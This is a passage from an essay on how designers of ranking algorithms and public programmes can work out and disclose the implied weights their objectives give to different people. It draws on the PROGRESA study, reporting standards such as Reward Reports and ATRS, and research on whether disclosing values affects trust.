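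Scoring each test and adding up the results would be a mistake, because the total would need its own weights. The tests also address different questions. If the fairer objective is easy to solve, the specifier can't cite difficulty as a reason for using the simple objective, but may still have a good moral reason. If the simple objective leaves Cal out, a tight bound on its losses doesn't justify it, because the bound doesn't count Cal's losses.

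## What specifiers should disclose

Other people can check a specifier's answers to those tests only if the specifier publishes them. Many specifiers would struggle to publish answers because they have never worked out how much weight their system gives each person. The formula may contain no multipliers, or the software may have learned its scores from data.

### Working out implied weights

The basic method is to hold the score fixed. The specifier finds two people whom the system ranks equally, or edits one person's record until it does, and then asks how much each of them would benefit. If the system treats a benefit of $B_i$ to person $i$ as exactly as good as a benefit of $B_j$ to person $j$, their implied weights satisfy

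$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{B_j}{B_i}$$

The person who has to gain more to reach the same rank has the lower weight.

Ruth and Tom, the two imaginary liver patients, score 4 and 2 under the five-year cap. If Tom could survive only one year without a transplant instead of three, he would also score 4. The liver would then give him 34 extra years and Ruth 11 for the same score, so each of her extra years counts about three times as much as each of his. A different pair of patients would give a different ratio, so several ratios are worth publishing, including some for people who usually rank low.

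How much each person counts depends on the unit of benefit. Suppose the software that picks mothers for health calls ranks Asha and Devi equally because a call would raise each woman's chance of listening by 0.3. They have equal weight if benefit is measured in weeks of listening. But if a week of messages does twice as much for Devi's health as for Asha's, a unit of Devi's health has half the weight of a unit of Asha's. Estimating how much people benefit is usually harder than editing records.

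### What a Mexican cash programme valued

A randomised trial can supply those estimates. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of about $20 a month. Officials ranked households by a poverty score that took account of income, family structure, housing and whether people spoke an indigenous language. They also randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to join in 1998. The other 186 had to wait until 2000, so researchers could compare the two groups and see which kinds of household gained most.

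The method has two steps. Björkegren and colleagues first used the trial to predict how the payments would change each household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. They then assumed that the value of paying household $i$ is

$$w_i\,(b_1v_{i1} + b_2v_{i2} + b_3v_{i3} + a)$$

and looked for the numbers that best explain the official ranking of 7,767 households. Here $w_i$ is the weight on the household's welfare, the three $v$ terms are the predicted changes in the three outcomes, each $b$ is the value of one outcome, and $a$ is the value of paying a household regardless of those changes.

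Weights alone could explain any ranking, even if officials placed no value on the outcomes. To test whether officials did value them, the researchers used characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that officials are unlikely to have cared about for their own sake, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. If the ranking favours households whose make-up means they gain more, that is evidence that officials valued the gains, but only if officials did not care about those characteristics for their own sake.

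The table converts the main results from logarithms into multipliers, each comparing a household with an otherwise similar one.

| Difference between households | Priority in the ranking | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The ranking is consistent with giving indigenous households' welfare slightly less weight than other people's, even though it placed them well above similar non-indigenous households. They gained so much more from the payments, mainly in consumption, that equal weights would have placed them higher still.

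That last finding is fragile. When Björkegren and colleagues measured gains in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight on indigenous households rose above 1, though relative to the other weights it was still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. Choosing between the two measures is a value assumption, because with logarithms an extra peso counts for more in a poor household before any weight applies. It is safer to conclude only that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households.

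The analysis also showed that PROGRESA's goals conflicted. It was an anti-poverty programme whose official aims included better health and schooling for poor children, but a ranking designed purely to raise school attendance would have favoured smaller and richer households. Officials who had seen this in advance could have decided openly which goal came first.

Implied weights don't prove what anyone intended. Officials may have been wrong about who would benefit, or the ranking may have reflected something the survey didn't measure, such as how needy a family seemed to its neighbours. A specifier who finds a surprising weight can still correct it. When the government revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose to about 1.06, while the extra weight on poorer households shrank.

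Outsiders can do this kind of analysis too. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls it a "value audit". It suggests that a local charity could, without policymakers' permission, audit a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing. The charity would need good estimates of who benefits, and few programmes have a trial like PROGRESA's to provide them. The people running a programme often have such estimates, because software that ranks people by predicted benefit produces them.

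### What to write down

Once specifiers know the weights, they can describe the objective in ten entries:

1. Who the objective counts, and which affected people it leaves out.
2. The unit of benefit.
3. The weights, both written and implied, with a few examples of people who would tie.
4. The rule that combines people's benefits.
5. The horizon and any discounting.
6. Any proxies, and what they stand in for.
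7. The reason for each of these choices: moral, computational or lack of data.
8. The alternatives that the specifier tried, and who would gain or lose under each.
9. Who approved the objective.
10. When somebody will review it, and what would trigger an earlier review.

The seventh entry takes the most honesty. If a choice had two reasons, the disclosure should give both. It should also say what the specifier would have chosen without limits on computing and data. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether tractability decided the matter. The eighth entry should include the range of weights over which the ranking stays the same.

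None of this has to be long. Here is an invented notice for an imaginary programme that phones new mothers:

> Each week our software ranks the 3,400 women who have answered a message in the past eight weeks, and health workers phone the top 200. It leaves out another 600 women whose numbers may no longer work. We lack the data to include them, and trying all 600 would take three weeks of calls. A woman earns one point for each week in which she listens to a message. We use listening in place of health, also for lack of data, because we can't measure health every week. Points for women at high risk count 1.5 times, so a call that would raise a high-risk woman's chance of listening by 20 percentage points ranks equally with one that would raise another woman's by 30. This is a moral choice, because we think women who are worse off should come first. The software adds up points over the next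 26 weeks, without discounting. Adding and not discounting are moral choices, but we stop at 26 weeks because of data. Our later predictions are poor, and with better ones we would count the whole first year. To save computing, the software ranks women one at a time instead of searching for the best possible list, which lost less than 2% of the points in small tests. We also simulated two alternatives. Equal weights would raise total listening by 2% but cut calls to high-risk women from 90 a week to 55. Calling everyone in turn would reach each woman within 17 weeks but lower total listening by 15%. Our director and a panel of ten enrolled women approved these choices in March. They will review them in September, or sooner if calls to high-risk women fall below 70 a week.

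Readers can now dispute specific choices. They may think that reaching 600 women, some of whom probably share a phone, justifies three weeks of calls. Few will have a view on whether 1.5 is the right multiplier, but many could say whether 20 points for one woman should rank equally with 30 for another. The stated reasons also show what kind of argument would help. Better predictions should justify extending the 26-week limit, but they wouldn't settle how much extra priority high-risk women deserve.

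A woman still can't learn from a general notice why she didn't get a call. Liver patients wanted that kind of individual explanation when they asked for a public tool to calculate their scores.

### What existing forms ask for

Several reporting forms already cover parts of the list. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that explains what a system maximises and that its developers keep updating. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model and report how well it works for different groups. CHEERS 2022 is a 28-item checklist for published studies in health economics. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithm.

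| Entry | Reward Reports | Model cards | CHEERS 2022 | ATRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Interests in and out of scope | Groups used in testing | Study population | No direct question |
| Unit and proxies | Yes | Measures of performance | Yes | No direct question |
| Weights and combining rule | How parts of the reward are scaled | No | Adjustments for priority groups | No |
| Horizon and discounting | Horizon | No | Both, with reasons | No |
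| Reasons for simplifying | Yes | Only for some choices | Only for some choices | Reasons for using the tool |
| Alternatives | Yes | No | Other treatments, not other objectives | Yes |
| Who is responsible | Yes | Developer | Funder | Named senior owner |
| Review | Schedule, triggers and log of changes | No | No | Maintenance schedule |

Reward Reports come closest, because they ask designers to justify choices that arise from "computational, statistical, and measurement limitations", and to explain how more computing power or better data would change them. That is almost the same as asking whether designers chose the objective because it was tractable. The reports also ask which measures designers monitor but leave out of the reward, such as differences between demographic groups, and why.

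Designers use the template to explain how they scaled the parts of a reward. Their answers would reveal a trade-off between speed and safety, for example, but not that a plain sum over listeners gives Devi the same weight as Asha. The template has no question about how much each person counts, so a developer could fill in every section without noticing that they had chosen these weights.

Gilbert and colleagues don't think a series of model cards would be enough, because a model card doesn't record why the designers chose a particular learning method or what evidence would make them reconsider. It also describes a model at one moment, whereas a system in use changes the data that its developers later train it on. To show how their own form works, they corresponded with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and then filled in the form for it. In doing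 so, they raised questions that Meta's model cards had left open, such as who could veto the chatbot's public operation.

CHEERS covers time best, because researchers who follow it report the time horizon and the discount rate and give a reason for each. They also report how effects differ between people and how they involved those affected. But CHEERS applies to published studies, which nobody has to revise when circumstances change.

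ATRS has the most official backing. In February 2024, ministers announced that all central government departments would have to use it, with some exemptions, and they encourage other public bodies to use it too, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Departments had published more than 50 records by May 2025, when the UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) introduced version 4 with simpler prompts. In March 2026, the government studied how well the records improve public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

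Departments already fill in the ATRS form, so improving it would take little extra work. Two more questions would cover most of what is missing: what is the tool designed to maximise, and how much does a benefit to one person count compared with the same benefit to another?

### Does stating values reduce trust?

Some researchers think scientists should declare their values as routinely as their funding. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reports on a commentary that argued for this after a dispute over hormone-disrupting chemicals. Eighteen prominent scientists had attacked a European Commission review of its policy, and more than 70 researchers had replied. The commentators thought declaring values would make research more objective and improve public trust.

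The philosopher Stephen John and others have objected that disclosure could reduce trust in research that is just as reliable as before. If people think good scientists keep values out of their work, a scientist who admits to having some will look biased.

This is a testable prediction. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, ran two online experiments on how people see scientists who acknowledge their values. In the first, participants saw one of six slides by a fictional scientist who had studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical common in consumer products. The scientist said that public health should be a top national priority, said that economic growth should be, or expressed no such view, and concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't.

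The results offered John some support. Stating a value seemed to make the scientist look less trustworthy, although the effect appeared to depend on whether participants shared the value and whether the conclusion went against it. The evidence was tentative because the analysis split a fairly small sample across several conditions.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults, who rated the scientist from 1 to 7 on qualities such as competence and responsibility.

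| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a value, or stated none | 4.94 and 5.05 | −0.12, not significant |
| Found no harm, or found harm | 4.48 and 5.47 | −0.99 |
| Valued public health rather than economic growth | – | +0.6 |

The penalty for stating a value was too small to distinguish from chance, though a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests it could be as large as 0.3 points. Which value the scientist stated mattered more, and the conclusion about BPA mattered most. Participants gave higher ratings to the scientist who put public health first, and once the analysis allowed for this, whether they shared the scientist's priority made no clear difference.

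The sample leaned liberal, with 574 liberals to 248 conservatives, and more than half of the participants had a degree. The researchers also initially forgot to ask participants about their own values and had to recontact them, so the comparison of shared and opposing values included fewer people. Even so, the replication is better evidence than the original, and it gives specifiers little reason to avoid disclosure for fear of losing trust.

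Neither experiment tested the disclosure of a weight. Learning that an algorithm counts your welfare half as much as your neighbour's is quite different from learning that a scientist cares about public health. It would probably reduce trust, and perhaps it should. Hicks and Lobato distinguish trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is whether that trust is deserved. By that distinction, a notice works if it leads people to distrust an unfair formula.

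Statements about motives can also become advertising. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* studies how people respond to a medical scientist who explains their reasons for developing diagnostic AI, and advises scientists to talk about their altruistic motives rather than their credentials or ambitions. That may be good advice on communication, but an organisation with excellent motives can still choose a bad objective. Weights and rejected alternatives are more useful to disclose than motives because outsiders can check them.

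John proposes that scientists hold all their public claims to fixed, high standards of evidence, which scientific institutions would set and enforce. People with different values could then rely on the same claims without asking what each scientist cares about. Harvard and Winsberg reply that no set of standards could be detailed enough to settle every choice in a model, and that deferring to a standard is also a value-laden decision. John's proposal works better for facts than for weights, because a health service can use a high standard of evidence to judge whether a drug prolongs life, but not to decide whether a year for Ana should count as much as a year for Cal.

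### Whose values should go in?

Even full disclosure does not establish that a specifier had the right to make the choice. Boden and McKendrick (2017), in *Model-Based Policymaking*, observe that public health modellers have no formal agreement about their professional duties, and that models, unlike new drugs, face few regulatory checks on their quality before governments use them. They suggest four duties: independence, transparency, doing good while avoiding harm, and justice. Under justice, they ask whether modellers can quantify the benefits and harms to different groups if a government acts on the model's results. They also propose ethics advisory groups to work between modellers and officials, and a searchable archive of the models behind policies.

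An advisory group would help a modeller who hadn't noticed a problem. But the group's values would be no more legitimate than the modeller's, and philosophers in the group would disagree among themselves.

Harvard and Winsberg want modelling teams to include patients, clinicians, officials and members of the public, but they accept that nobody can vote on everything. A complex health model involves hundreds or thousands of decisions. They suggest that a team decide at the start which of three methods to use for each kind of decision:

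- Everybody on the team takes part in pivotal decisions, where the best choice is uncertain, the effect on results is large, or members would pull in different directions.
- The team follows published guidelines where they exist, as for discount rates.
- Modellers make the more technical decisions alone and explain them, or at least admit that they are hard to explain.

The pairings are only examples, since Harvard and Winsberg leave each team to match methods to decisions. In the imaginary phone programme, the 1.5 multiplier is clearly pivotal, while the method of estimating who will listen is a technical matter. Discounting is harder to classify. Using a guideline rate saves time, but a rate that suits hospital budgets may not suit an 18-month programme, so somebody should check how much the rate matters before adopting it.

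The philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who counted the value choices in the Global Burden of Disease study, thinks scientists should base at least their headline results on the public's values, according to Harvard and Winsberg. Scientists could learn these values from surveys, referendums or organised discussions, and report the effect of other values separately. Competing research teams would then start from the same values, and citizens would seldom need to check whether a study reflects its authors' politics.

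Soazig Le Bihan objects that a polarised public may have no common values to use, and that a majority may hold values that harm a minority. Schroeder answers the second objection by proposing to remove racist, sexist and factually mistaken views, and to give extra weight to the values of groups that suffer exclusion or discrimination. Le Bihan replies that deciding what to remove requires its own moral judgement, and that it isn't clear why the majority would agree to any of this.

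Her second objection is especially serious when the public is choosing how much people count, because the majority would be setting the minority's weight as well as its own. Some limits on what a survey can decide therefore seem necessary, much as constitutions limit what voters can do to one another. Polarisation is easier to handle. The specifier can calculate the ranking under each side's weights, and if the same people come first both times, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If different people come first, an elected body should choose, and the disclosure should name that body.

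The Mexican study shows that surveys of this kind are feasible. In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 residents which households should get payments, adjusting the choices until each person was indifferent between two options. The median answers implied a weight of about 1.07 for indigenous households, compared with 0.84 in the original ranking. In this case, using the residents' values would have moved indigenous households further up the ranking and slightly improved average consumption, health and school attendance.

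People find some of these questions much harder to answer. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, uses explicit "moral weights" to compare saving lives with raising incomes. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a study that helped inform these weights. People in the study compared, for example, saving a five-year-old's life with doubling one person's consumption for a year. A substantial share always chose to save another life, however many people would otherwise have received cash. They may have meant it, or they may have been refusing to put a price on a life, and GiveWell can't simply use an infinite weight in its calculations. GiveWell later gave more weight to saving lives, partly because of this study, and commissioned new research in 2025.

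Consulting only the people who use a service avoids some of these difficulties but leaves out others with a stake in it. Harvard and Winsberg point out that people without asthma also have a stake in an asthma model. Everyone pays for the treatment, anyone might develop the disease, and restricting antibiotics to prevent it would affect people with infections. Similarly, the panel of ten mothers in the invented notice is unlikely to include a woman who has lost her phone.

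### Can a disclosure excuse a bad choice?

A specifier might treat disclosure as permission to leave the objective unchanged. The programme could admit that the objective leaves out 600 women, then go on leaving them out for years. As Harvard and Winsberg say, a model can be transparent and still reflect the wrong values. They think transparency requires at least a commitment to revise.

Specifiers should record the reason for each choice and its review date in the same document. A choice made because data are missing should lapse when the data arrive, unless the specifier can give another reason for it. Entries such as "for simplicity" shouldn't count as reasons, since they don't identify what was difficult or what would make it easier.

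More fundamentally, Harvard and Winsberg doubt that modellers can say what drove their decisions, because thousands of small choices depend on one another and each mixes beliefs about the world with preferences about outcomes. This is probably true of a large model as a whole, but the weight it gives each person is easier to report than the motives behind it. A team that can't remember why it left out a multiplier can still calculate how much each person counts, and so can an outside auditor.

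Schroeder points out that few people have the time or skill to trace their disagreement with a complicated study back to a particular assumption. But it may be enough if a few people can. Researchers and patient groups exposed the age gap in the liver score without most patients on the list having to do the calculations themselves. They could have exposed it much sooner if the health service had published the scores of a typical 30-year-old and a typical 65-year-old who were equally ill.
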